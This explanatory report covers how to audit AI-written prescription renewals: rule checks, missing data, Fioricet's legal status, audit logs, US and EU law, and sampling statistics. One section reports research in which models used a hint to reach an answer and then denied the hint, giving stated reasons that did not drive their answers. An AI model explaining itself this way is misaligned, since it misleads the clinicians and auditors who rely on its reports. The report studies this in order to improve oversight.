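Broad clauses make these distinctions less clear. If a hospital's policy requires every prescription to be clinically appropriate, some physicians would count the diphenhydramine renewal as a violation too, so the number of violations depends partly on who counts them. An auditor can limit the confusion by reporting breaches of specific rules separately from breaches of the general clause.

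### Rules about the prescription, the patient and the clinician's judgement

Some rules can be checked from the prescription alone. Others also require facts about the patient, and some require a clinician's judgement. The Doctronic agreement includes all three kinds.

| Requirement in the Doctronic agreement | What a check needs | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is on the approved list | The drug code and the list in force that day | The prescription |
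| The supply is 30, 60 or 90 days | The quantity and the directions | The prescription |
| No newer prescription has a different dose or schedule | The patient's medication history | Patient data |
| The drug does not interact harmfully with the patient's other medicines | Everything the patient takes, and a table of interactions | Patient data |
| The patient has had "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests" | Test results, and a decision about which tests count | Patient data and judgement |
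| The renewal is "clinically appropriate" | A clinician's view of the whole case | Judgement |

Even a rule about days' supply can be ambiguous. Sixty tablets with the directions "one or two a day as needed" last from 30 to 60 days. The policy has to state which figure to use, for example the one based on the highest dose the directions allow.

The data needed for a check depend on the rule as well as the drug. Most states let pharmacists give emergency refills from the dispensing history, though Arizona and Oklahoma allow this only in declared emergencies. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the drug must not be a controlled substance, and the pharmacist must first have made a good-faith effort to reach the prescriber. A computer could check part of this rule from the dispensing history, but it would also need a record of the pharmacist's calls. A hospital's own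 renewal policy for the same drug might also require a kidney test, so a refill could satisfy state law but violate the hospital's policy.

A hospital can turn part of a judgement rule into a data rule by being more specific. It could replace "appropriate surveillance laboratory tests" with "a creatinine test within the past 12 months", creatinine being a blood measure of kidney function. The software then gives the same answer every time. But a patient whose last test was 13 months ago, after ten years of stable results, fails the rule even though many physicians would waive it. The hospital can let a physician record an exception, which brings back judgement but shows the auditor who made the exception and why. Hospitals can use an AI reviewer for the parts of the rule that still need judgement, though it may give different answers for the same case.

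### One renewal, step by step

A rule check is a computer test that always gives the same answer for the same recorded facts. Suppose the hypothetical hospital group has a rule that patients may renew metformin, a diabetes drug, only if a test in the past 12 months showed an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood) of at least 30. The AI system proposes 180 tablets of 500 mg, one to be taken twice a day.

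The software first has to identify the drug. A prescription might use the generic name metformin or the brand name Glucophage, and might also include a National Drug Code (NDC), a number that identifies the manufacturer, product and package. The software looks up the name or code in a drug database to find the active ingredient, strength and form.

This step can easily go wrong. The Drug Enforcement Administration's proposal *Schedules of Controlled Substances Removal of Exemption Status for Inactive Butalbital Products* (2026) lists capsules called Geone twice, under two companies, as 59743-0004 and 59743-004. These are probably the same code with and without a padding zero, but software that compares them character by character would treat them as different products. The form of the drug can matter too. In May 2025, University of Utah Health Plans' *Formulary Change Notice* withdrew coverage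 from a headache capsule and recommended a tablet with the same ingredients in the same strengths. A check that matched only ingredients and strengths could not apply that rule.

Once the check has identified the drug, it looks for the patient's latest eGFR and its date. It then compares both with the rule and returns pass, fail or cannot tell.

| What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|
| eGFR of 72, four months ago | Pass |
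| eGFR of 24, four months ago | Fail |
| No test in the past year, and the software sees only the hospital's own laboratory | Cannot tell |
| No test in the past year, and the policy requires a result on file at the hospital | Fail |

The last two rows describe the same chart, which has no test result in it. This violates a policy that the hospital must hold the result. If the policy only requires that the patient has had the test, the software can't determine whether it was violated, because she may have been tested at another laboratory. Policies often don't specify which of these they require, and the programmer then chooses without telling anyone.

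### Why missing data must not count as a pass

Software can easily pass a prescription by accident when data is missing. A programmer might write the kidney rule as "warn if eGFR is below 30". If the patient has no eGFR on record, no warning appears, and the screen looks the same as it would for a patient with healthy kidneys. The same thing happens in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, where a search for patients whose eGFR is below 30 leaves out everyone whose eGFR is blank.

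Suppose that 4,000 of the hospital group's 20,000 monthly prescriptions fall under the kidney rule. The check passes 3,395, fails five, and finds no recent result for the other 600. If the monthly report counts missing results as passes, it will show five violations, or about 0.1%. The true number could be anywhere from five to 605, or 0.1% to 15.1%. It may well be near the bottom of that range, but the group can't tell from this data.

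The 600 may also break the rule at a different rate from patients whose results are on file, because patients without a recent result are more likely to have missed appointments or to get their care elsewhere.

A pass can be wrong even when no data are missing, because the record being checked may not match the facts. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told *The Salt Lake Tribune* that the database Doctronic searches for earlier prescriptions connects to about 95% of pharmacies. Suppose a cardiologist halves a patient's dose and the patient fills the new prescription at an unconnected pharmacy. The system finds only the old dose, which matches the bottle in the patient's photograph, so the renewal passes, even though the rule is that a newer prescription with a different dose must go to a clinician.

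The same problem arises when a laboratory files a result under the wrong patient, or when a patient reports a test she never had. No change to the rule would catch these errors. Staff can find them only by comparing the record with something outside it, for example by phoning a sample of patients or requesting records from another clinic.

### Blocking a prescription or reporting it later

A hospital can use the same rule to block prescriptions that fail it before they go out, or to list the failures among a day's or a month's prescriptions that have already gone out.

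The hospital must decide in advance what a blocking check does when the answer is "cannot tell". The safest choice is to escalate the case to a clinician, but in the example above this would add 600 cases a month. If the hospital lets these cases through to spare the clinicians, it gives up the protection for the patients it knows least about. Staff working from a report have more time, so they can request results from outside laboratories and find out how many of the 600 were violations.

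The two methods can give different results for the same prescription. Suppose the AI system issues a renewal at 9 a.m., when the patient's last kidney test is 13 months old, and a new result arrives at 3 p.m. A report run at the end of the month may include the afternoon's result and pass the renewal. To establish whether the renewal complied when the system issued it, the report must use only what was in the record at 9 a.m., which is possible only if the hospital logged those inputs.

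Another advantage of reports is that staff can correct a rule and rerun it on past prescriptions. If a programmer enters a minimum eGFR of 20 instead of the policy's 30, the blocking check will allow a prescription for a patient with an eGFR of 24, and a report that uses the same rule will miss the error. It is safer for someone else to write the report's rules directly from the policy.

### A controlled substance on Utah's drug list

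Two simple rules can also contradict each other. The Doctronic agreement excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. But the second entry on its drug list is a headache medicine that combines acetaminophen, caffeine and butalbital, a barbiturate sedative. Doctronic's public list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, gives the brand name Fioricet and states on the same page that the programme excludes controlled substances.

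Whether this is a contradiction depends on the legal status of the combination, and federal and state law appear to differ.

Under federal law, butalbital alone is in Schedule III, the third of five classes of controlled substances, but the DEA may exempt a product from some of the controls if its other ingredients make abuse unlikely. The test for butalbital products dates from 1967 and requires at least 70 mg of acetaminophen, or 188 mg of aspirin, for every 15 mg of barbiturate.

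A Fioricet capsule contains 50 mg of butalbital, so it needs about 233 mg of acetaminophen to qualify (50 ÷ 15 × 70), and it has 300 mg. Fiorinal, a similar product made with aspirin, would need about 627 mg of aspirin but has only 325 mg, so it remains a Schedule III drug. The reasoning was that the liver damage caused by a large dose of acetaminophen should deter people from taking too much.

DEA no longer believes this. In the Federal Register (2022), it proposed ending every butalbital exemption because people were abusing the exempt products anyway and online sellers were taking advantage of their status. DEA's *Status and Trends Update* slides from 2024 list the final rule as still under review. A much narrower proposal followed in May 2026. According to DEA, it would end the exemptions for 160 of the 189 exempt butalbital products because they are no longer sold, and it would not affect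 products still on the market. Fioricet products with active codes on DEA's table were therefore still exempt under federal law that month.

The exemption applies to particular products, not to the combination of ingredients. DEA's *Table of Exempted Prescription Products* (2025) lists each exempt product by company and drug code. According to the DEA slides, the agency has granted no new exemptions since May 2021, and some manufacturers already label exempt products as Schedule III. Two bottles with the same ingredients can therefore have different federal status. Doctronic's list gives only the ingredients and a brand name, which is not enough to tell them apart.

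**Utah law.** Schedule III of the Utah Code (May 2025 version) covers anything that contains "any quantity of a derivative of barbituric acid", such as butalbital, "unless specifically excepted". The schedule does not itself except combinations with acetaminophen, although another part of Utah law might. The Utah Administrative Code lists butalbital as a Schedule III controlled substance and requires the state's prescription database to collect information about it. In its 2022 proposal, DEA also named Utah among at least 15 states that apply Schedule III controls to the products DEA had exempted.

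None of these sources settles the question alone. The passage of the administrative code that covers butalbital also describes gabapentin, a drug for nerve pain and seizures, as a "noncontrolled substance". That is out of date, because Utah moved gabapentin to Schedule V on 1 May 2024, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Gabapentin Fact Sheet* (2024). The DEA's list of states also leaves out Iowa, even though the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *Notice of scheduling* (2019) had put all butalbital products in Schedule III three years earlier.

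Still, the three sources agree, and Utah most likely treated the combination as a controlled substance when the parties signed the agreement. The agreement doesn't specify whether "controlled substances" means those on the federal schedules or on Utah's, but it leaves in force every state law it does not expressly waive. A Fioricet renewal could therefore comply with the drug list but violate the exclusion of controlled substances.

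This is a fault in the policy. It doesn't show that Doctronic's system ever renewed Fioricet, and the agreement rates Utah published in May cover all drugs together. It also doesn't show that anyone meant to include a controlled substance. Whoever compiled the list may have checked only the federal rules, under which including Fioricet was defensible.

The result of a rule check depends on which list the programmer chose. A check against the agreement's drug list would pass Fioricet. A check against DEA's table would pass it if the table included its drug code. A check against Utah's schedule would fail it, or return "cannot tell" until a lawyer had ruled out an exception. All three programs could work correctly and still disagree, because the policy is ambiguous about Fioricet.

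The error could also have affected other rules, because software that records a controlled drug as uncontrolled would skip the checks required for controlled drugs. When Utah made gabapentin a controlled substance, prescribers needed a state controlled-substance licence and a DEA registration to prescribe it. Federal law also generally requires the prescriber to have examined the patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled substance online, with limited exceptions for telemedicine. This requirement will apply to Fioricet if DEA ends the drug's exemption.

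Utah has since dropped the combination, but an auditor reviewing earlier renewals still needs the list in force on the day of each one. Counting the entries is not enough to identify the version. Doctronic's public list had 190 entries in March 2026, the same number as the state's shortened list, but it still included the headache medicine and flecainide and lacked the lidocaine patch on the agreement's list. A check should record a date or version number for every list it uses. A check that runs in several states also needs each state's schedules and the dates they changed.

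### How well hospital software catches unsafe orders

Hospitals have checked prescriptions against rules for decades. When a physician orders a drug, the ordering software can warn about an allergy, an interaction or an excessive dose. The best-known test of these warnings comes from the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospital safety. In the test, hospital staff enter orders for made-up patients into their own software and record whether it warns them. The orders are modelled on real ones that injured or killed patients.

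*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (Classen, Holmgren, Co and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from 2,314 hospitals. The average hospital's software caught 53.9% of the unsafe orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018.

The software did much better on basic checks than on advanced ones, which require more information about the patient. The average score for basic checks, such as allergies, rose from 69.8% to 85.6%. For advanced checks, such as whether a drug suits the patient's laboratory results or diagnosis, it rose from 29.6% to 46.1%. Renewals of long-term drugs depend heavily on advanced checks, because the patient has usually taken the drug before and the main question is whether anything has changed.

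These scores show whether each hospital had switched on and configured the right warnings. They don't measure the limits of the technology, because a hospital may own software that can check kidney function and never turn that feature on. The results are from 2018, and hospitals may have improved since. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen et al., 2023) found that hospitals whose clinicians liked their software better tended to score higher on the Leapfrog test. This is some reason to doubt that better checking has to make software more annoying, although the study can't establish cause and effect.

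A warning also has to change what the clinician does. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 warnings. In a 2018 study of inpatients, the same group found that clinicians overrode about 73% of warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

An override may be reasonable. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the "allergy" may be an upset stomach from long ago. In the outpatient study, reviewers judged about 53% of overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of warning. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney warnings at similar rates (77% and 78%), but the reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

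Clinicians therefore wrongly dismissed about six of every 100 allergy warnings and about 69 of every 100 kidney warnings. The kidney warnings were mostly right, and the problem was that clinicians ignored them, whereas the allergy warnings mostly needed better rules so that fewer appeared. An auditor who looked only at the override rates would think the two kinds of warning equally troublesome.

Whether an override violates policy depends on how the hospital wrote the rule. If the rule requires physicians to consider kidney function, a physician who reads the warning and continues may have complied. If it forbids metformin below an eGFR of 30, the same override is a violation, and the software shouldn't have allowed it. Hospitals that use warnings for both kinds of rule should label them differently, or the override log will mix violations with ordinary clinical decisions.

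When an AI system issues prescriptions by itself, no clinician is there to override a warning, so the hospital or company has to decide in advance whether each warning blocks the prescription, escalates it or has no effect. If it keeps the settings that clinicians were used to overriding, it may send most cases to a physician. If it turns off the warnings that clinicians usually dismissed, it could lose useful kidney warnings along with the pointless ones.

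### Writing the rules with language models

Before a computer can check prescriptions against a written policy, somebody has to turn the policy into code. This is slow for a hospital with hundreds of pages of policy, but language models can now write a first draft. Once staff have approved the code, it runs as ordinary software without the model. It gives the same answer each time for the same prescription, unlike an AI reviewer that reads every prescription afresh.

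Yan, Ong, Grabowska and colleagues (2024) tested a similar task in *Large language models facilitate the generation of electronic health record phenotyping algorithms*. They asked several models, including GPT-4, to write rules and database searches to find patients with type 2 diabetes, dementia or an underactive thyroid in hospital records. The models were good at naming the relevant diagnoses, tests and drugs. They were weaker at combining these with the right "and" and "or", so some searches missed many patients with the disease and others included many without it.

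Models have improved a great deal since then and would probably make fewer of these mistakes now. The mistakes are still worth testing for because they are hard to see. A rule that contains all the right terms looks correct to a busy pharmacist even if it requires a kidney test *or* a visit when the policy requires both.

Amazon Web Services sells a more formal version of the idea, described in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy with Automated Reasoning checks* (2025). A customer uploads a policy document, and a language model converts it into logical rules, which the customer can inspect and test. The software then uses mathematical logic to check whether an AI system's answers are consistent with those rules. It can also report that a statement is too ambiguous to translate, which is more useful than a guess. The 99% is the company's own figure, and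 it doesn't measure how often the rules match what the writers of a hospital's prescribing policy meant.

A hospital can test drafted rules with invented prescriptions for which it already knows the right answer. For the metformin rule, these should include eGFR values of 29, 30 and 31, results from just under and just over a year ago, a missing result, and a result in the wrong units. A pharmacist should work out the expected answers from the written policy, without looking at the code. Staff should rerun the whole set whenever the policy, the drug database or the software changes.

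Such tests can't resolve a question that the policy leaves open. A model asked to "exclude controlled substances" could write working code from either the federal schedules or Utah's. If it used the federal schedules, and the pharmacist writing the tests had the same ones in mind, the code would pass every test and still allow Fioricet. Someone with authority over the policy has to choose which schedules apply before anyone writes the code.

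## The records an audit depends on

An auditor can apply a policy only to facts that somebody recorded. For an AI-written prescription, those facts should be in the audit log, the time-stamped record of what the AI system received, produced and did, and of what people did with its output. Hospitals already log activity in the EHR, such as who opened a chart and when. But as *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out, these logs don't capture the use of AI models, so a hospital has to arrange for most of the record itself.

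### One disputed renewal

Suppose the hypothetical hospital group's AI system renews a 70-year-old woman's metformin at 1,000 mg twice a day. Three weeks later she is admitted to hospital with failing kidneys, and her daughter complains. Her chart shows an eGFR of 24 from five days before the renewal, and the group's policy requires at least 30.

A complete log shows that at 9:02 the AI system requested recent results from an outside laboratory, but the connection failed. The system used the latest result it had, an eGFR of 48 from ten months earlier, and the kidney check passed. The system then proposed 500 mg twice a day. At 9:06 a physician opened the draft, doubled the dose and signed. The result of 24 reached the chart the next day. From the chart alone, it looks as though the system ignored the test.

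Whether this was a violation depends on whether the policy means the test itself or the result on file. Either way, the group now knows that it has to repair a laboratory connection and ask a physician about a dose. It could not have learned this from an incomplete log.

| Missing item | Question that nobody can then answer |
|---|---|
| Patient data as they stood at 9:02 | Did the system have the result of 24, or only the 48? |
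| Conversation with the patient | Did she mention any trouble with her kidneys? |
| Model and prompt version | Had the group tested this version, or had the vendor changed it since? |
| Retrieved documents | Did the system use the current renewal policy or an old copy? |
| Tool calls | Did the system ask for outside results, and what came back? |
| Output | What dose did the system propose? |
| Rule results | Did the kidney check pass, fail or return "cannot tell"? |
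| Human edits | Who doubled the dose? |
| Approver | Did a physician decide this case, or did a protocol cover it? |
| Times | Did the physician sign before the result of 24 arrived? |
| What the pharmacy dispensed | Did the patient receive the higher dose, and when? |

The prompt is the set of instructions the developer gives the model. Retrieved documents are texts the software looks up and passes to the model. A tool call is a request from the model to other software, such as a laboratory database.

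Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for such records. It has nine fields for each use of a model: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback. The software sends its first message when the model starts running, so a record exists even if the model then fails. Later messages add the output and the outcome under the same identifier.

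The age of the data matters as much as the values. Noori and colleagues used MedLog in a Swiss intensive care unit to study BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last laboratory measurement rose from under two hours to over 22 hours. A low score that only reflected old data might have reassured a clinician. Earlier testing had reported a minor effect, but it excluded the periods when key measurements were missing. In the metformin case, the log therefore needs the date of the measurement of 48 and the time the system received it, as well as the number.

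A hospital can't reliably fill gaps in its records by running the model again, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. At UC San Diego Health, a model used patients' charts to answer questions about sepsis care, answering each question several times. Noori and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was about identifying an infection. For about one in six combinations of patient and question, at least one answer differed from the others.

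### Joining the vendor's log to the chart and the pharmacy

Usually no single organisation holds the whole record. The AI vendor has the conversation and the model's output, the hospital has the chart and the signature, and the pharmacy has the dispensing record.

The simplest way to join these records is to pass identifiers along with the prescription. The vendor's software numbers each run and writes that number into the order in the EHR. The EHR adds its own order number and sends it to the pharmacy, which stores it with its own prescription number. An auditor can then trace a bottle of tablets back to the conversation.

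Without shared identifiers, the auditor has to match records by name, drug and date. This fails when a patient has two metformin orders in the same week, for example because a physician cancelled the first and replaced it. The link between a prescription and the record of its dispensing is often the weakest. The US standard for electronic prescriptions includes a message that pharmacies can use to tell the prescriber whether they dispensed all, part or none of a prescription, but not every pharmacy sends it.

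Clock errors can also make events appear out of order. If the hospital's clock runs five minutes slow, a physician who signed the metformin renewal at 9:06 appears to have signed it at 9:01, before the system requested the laboratory results. The name on an entry can be misleading, because the EHR may record the vendor's software as the user. Noori and colleagues recommend logging at least the process that called the model and, where possible, the person who started that process.

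### Finding gaps by comparing counts

A log with missing entries can look complete on its own. Staff can find the gaps by comparing it with another organisation's records.

Suppose that in one month the hospital group's EHR contains 20,000 AI-written prescriptions and the vendor's log contains 19,940. The log seems to be missing 60. When staff match the identifiers, they find 75 prescriptions in the EHR with no entry in the log, and 15 entries in the log with no order in the EHR. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in the totals, which would match exactly if there were equal numbers of each.

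The 75 missing from the vendor's log may date from an hour when the logging software was down. The 15 may be test cases, and the 30 that pharmacies didn't confirm may include failed transmissions. The 75 are the most serious because an auditor who chooses cases from the log can't select any of them, and all 20 of the group's violations could be among them.

This comparison finds only prescriptions recorded in at least one of the systems. A company such as Doctronic may have no hospital chart to compare with its log. In that case, the best independent count would come from the pharmacies or the network that carries prescriptions to them.

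### Detecting later changes to the log

Someone who controls the log could also alter it after a complaint. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed governance framework for clinical AI, uses a hash chain to protect its audit records. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length number that serves as the text's fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

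In a toy formula, each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by three, adding the new eGFR value, and dividing by 97. The first calculation uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Original eGFR | Original fingerprint | eGFR after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 2 | 24 | 46 | 34 | 56 |
| 3 | 58 | 2 | 58 | 32 |

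Changing the second value from 24 to 34 would turn a failed kidney check into a pass. It would also change the fingerprints of that entry and the next one, so an auditor who recalculated the chain would get 56 where the log has 46. The toy formula is easy to defeat because adding 97 to a value leaves its fingerprint the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has found a practical way to produce two texts with the same fingerprint.

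A vendor that can rewrite the log can also recalculate the later fingerprints. To detect this, the hospital can have the vendor send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. If the vendor then changes an older entry, its chain no longer matches the fingerprint the auditor holds. The chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start, or one that the software never wrote.

### What opening times and edits reveal

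If the physician opened the metformin draft at 9:06:10 and signed it at 9:06:50, the EHR's log may show whether she opened the laboratory results in those 40 seconds. An approval after two seconds, or 40 approvals in one minute, is strong evidence that nobody read the cases properly at that point.

Even this evidence can mislead, because the physician may have studied the chart in clinic an hour earlier, or the software may have displayed the kidney result beside the draft. Long opening times are weaker evidence, because a draft can stay open for ten minutes while the physician takes a phone call.

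A physician's edit to an AI-written prescription tells an auditor more about her review of the part she changed than about her review of the rest. If she doubles the dose, the edit shows that she looked at the dose, but not whether she considered the patient's kidney function.

Noori and colleagues had a similar problem at a hospital in Vietnam, where they logged whether clinicians responded to a model's alerts about tetanus. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for patients with the most severe disease. They may have been tired of alerts, unsure how to interpret them, or already aware that the patient was very ill, but the log entry was the same in each case.

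### Why the model's written reasons are not proof

Many AI systems give reasons with their recommendations, such as "renewal appropriate because kidney function is stable". The model generates these reasons too, and they may leave out whatever influenced the recommendation. An auditor who treats them as a record of why the system recommended renewal could therefore be misled.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models used a hint in the question to reach their answer and then denied there was a hint. In a renewal conversation, the hint might be a patient's remark that her last doctor always renewed the drug. The model could recommend renewal because of that remark but cite her kidney function as the reason.

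*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which Afolabi and colleagues removed a model's reasoning steps one at a time as it answered medical questions. They counted a step as a cause of the answer only if removing it changed that answer. The review also warns that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

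*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that, on 150 medical licensing exam questions, correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones, meaning that the stated reasons had less influence on the answer. A record of accurate recommendations is therefore no evidence that the explanations are genuine.

Removal tests can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a system refuses a renewal because the patient is pregnant and has an eGFR of 24. If a researcher removes only one of these facts, the system still refuses, so the test counts neither as a cause, although both are good reasons to refuse. This could explain some of the low scores for correct answers, since a model that is strong in a subject may have several ways to reach the same answer.

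For a disputed renewal, the auditor can test how much an input affects the model's recommendation. She takes the stored inputs for the metformin case, changes the eGFR from 48 to 24, and runs the same version of the model 20 times with each value. If it recommends renewal 19 times out of 20 with both, the kidney result had little effect on its recommendation, regardless of the reasons in its written explanation. This test shows how the model tends to behave but can't prove what happened in the original run. Hospitals should still keep the written reasons, because they are part of what the physician saw before signing.

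### What US law requires

Three sets of federal rules cover parts of this record.

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals and the vendors that handle patient data for them to "record and examine activity" in systems that contain electronic patient information (section 164.312(b)). It also requires them to regularly review records such as audit logs. The rule doesn't list which events to log or specifically require a copy of an AI system's output. Hospitals must keep the documentation required by the rule for six years, but it's unclear whether that period applies to raw logs. The government proposed a stricter version in January 2025, so compliance staff should confirm which text is in force.

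DEA's rules for electronic prescriptions of controlled substances, in part 1311 of Title 21 of the federal regulations, are much more specific. An assistant may prepare the prescription, but only the practitioner may sign it, using two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a fingerprint. The software must log who creates, alters, signs, transmits or deletes a prescription, when they do it and whether the action succeeds. It must prevent changes to the log and check it for security incidents every day. The required records must be available for at least two years. Even these rules don't specifically require a copy of what an AI system proposed before the practitioner edited it.

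The third set applies to developers whose EHR software ONC certifies. The HTI-1 rule required them to supply details about the predictive AI in their products and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), to publicly disclose how they managed its risks. A new ONC rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. ONC published it on 28 October 2026, and the removal takes effect on 28 December, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

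ONC had also proposed removing all 13 privacy and security criteria. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reported that the American Hospital Association objected that this could shift risk and cost from developers to hospitals. ONC kept all 13, including those that require certified software to record activity in an audit log and be able to detect changes to the log.

HTI-5 therefore keeps the general logging requirements but reduces what a hospital can expect to know about the model. The log may show that version 4.2 wrote a prescription, but certification no longer requires the developer to explain how it built and tested that version. According to The Legal 500, many of the removed capabilities will probably depend on contracts in future. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may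 also have duties under FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law.

HTI-1 also required certified software to export users' feedback on decision support, with the action taken, the user, the date and the location. A hospital that uses this export in its audits would be wise to require it in the contract as well.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU AI Act explicitly requires logging for AI systems it classes as high-risk. According to the International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices*, these include software that is itself a medical device and must undergo third-party assessment. Software that recommends prescriptions for individual patients would probably qualify.

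The EU AI Act's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. *Article 19* requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the system, such as hospitals.

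These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as employment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date would normally apply to prescribing software.

AI regulated as a medical device may never have to comply with the EU's AI Act in full. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a December 2025 European Commission proposal would exempt medical devices from most of the Act. In the negotiations over the July amendment, the EU's member states insisted on keeping the Act's requirements alongside device law. The trade association MedTech Europe now sees the revision of device law as the place to settle whether both should apply.

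The six-month minimum is short for drugs that people take for years. If a patient receives a 90-day renewal in January and complains in August, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the entries for that renewal.

### Which AI drafts belong in the medical record

Hospitals disagree with vendors, auditors and their own lawyers about which AI drafts and transcripts belong in the legal medical record, the hospital's official account of a patient's care.

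Two lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, a firm that advises health companies, have suggested how to decide what belongs in the medical record. James Flynn asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. Prompts and confidence scores may be useful in an audit even if they don't belong beside the clinician's note, and he warns that keeping too much creates risk in litigation. Alaap Shah would put clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, keep system logs and confidence scores in a separate technical file, and leave drafts and advice to a retention policy.

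The 500 mg proposal in the metformin case is hard to classify. It could count as a draft under Shah's scheme, and the hospital might then delete it after a few months. Under Flynn's test, it may belong in the medical record because the physician used it as the starting point for her decision. It is also the auditor's best evidence that she raised the dose.

The lawyers have a good reason to keep the note short, since a physician treating the woman in an emergency needs to find her current dose and kidney function without reading pages of prompts. But a court can order the hospital to produce a separate file, and HIPAA generally gives patients access to records that a hospital used to make decisions about them, wherever it stores them. Deleting drafts early may also destroy evidence that would help the hospital. A practical compromise is to keep the signed prescription in the medical record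 and the draft in a linked audit file, for at least as long as the patient can sue.

### The privacy cost of keeping everything

The conversation about renewing metformin might include unrelated remarks about depression, drinking or a violent husband. Every extra copy of the record is another that a thief could steal or an employee could misuse. Detailed logs also let managers monitor clinicians second by second for purposes other than safety.

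In its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic promised to log every decision point and to store no patient data beyond what continuity of care and quality assurance require. The company can keep both promises if it counts the log as quality assurance, but then the second promise barely limits what it stores.

The number of records varies greatly between systems. In the pilots run by Noori and colleagues, the Swiss intensive care model generated about 1,056 records per patient, while a model in New York that predicted missed appointments generated fewer than four.

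They suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, and keeping detailed traces for less time than summaries. A reference protects privacy, but it has to point to the value the system used. A link to the latest eGFR in the woman's chart would now show 24, but the system had only the earlier reading of 48.

Another option is to keep detailed traces for only a sample of cases. If the hospital group kept tool calls for a random 10% of its 20,000 monthly prescriptions, it would have them for two of the 20 violations on average. There would be a 90% chance that nobody could establish why the system missed the woman's result. The group would do better to keep full traces of every case until most complaints have arrived, perhaps for a year or two, and then delete the parts of the conversation that played no role in the decision.

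## What a sample of prescriptions can prove

Software can check every prescription against a fixed rule, so the hypothetical hospital group doesn't need a sample to find renewals of more than 90 days. For rules that call for a clinician's judgement, reviewers read an audit sample, because the group can't afford to have them read all 20,000 prescriptions a month. If they find no violations in the sample, the group can calculate an upper limit for the violation rate, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

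### The highest violation rate a clean sample allows

If a share p of prescriptions violates policy, a prescription picked at random complies with probability 1 − p, and n prescriptions picked independently all comply with probability (1 − p)^n. For example, if 1% of prescriptions violate policy, a random sample of 250 will contain no violations about 8% of the time.

By convention, an auditor rules out a violation rate at 95% confidence if that rate would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test is the one for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. Solving for p gives:

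p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean reviews | Highest violation rate consistent with them | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 1 in 17 |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 334 |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

Dividing three by the number of clean reviews gives nearly the same answer. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to doctors who read or report a series of operations in which a complication never happened.

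Some software gives a higher limit for the same data. GraphPad's Prism leaves a 2.5% chance, rather than 5%, that the true rate is above the limit, according to the company's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero*. By that method, the limit after 250 clean reviews is 1.46%. Both figures are correct, so an audit report should state which method it used.

A clean sample is good evidence that violations aren't common, but it can easily miss rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes only 299 clean tests. But 250 tests will find nothing 78% of the time if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and 97.5% of the time if it is 1 in 10,000.

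A very low violation rate is also hard to prove when the system meets the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit the hospital wants to prove, an auditor who reviews 29,956 prescriptions will still find at least one violation 78% of the time, and will then need an even larger sample.

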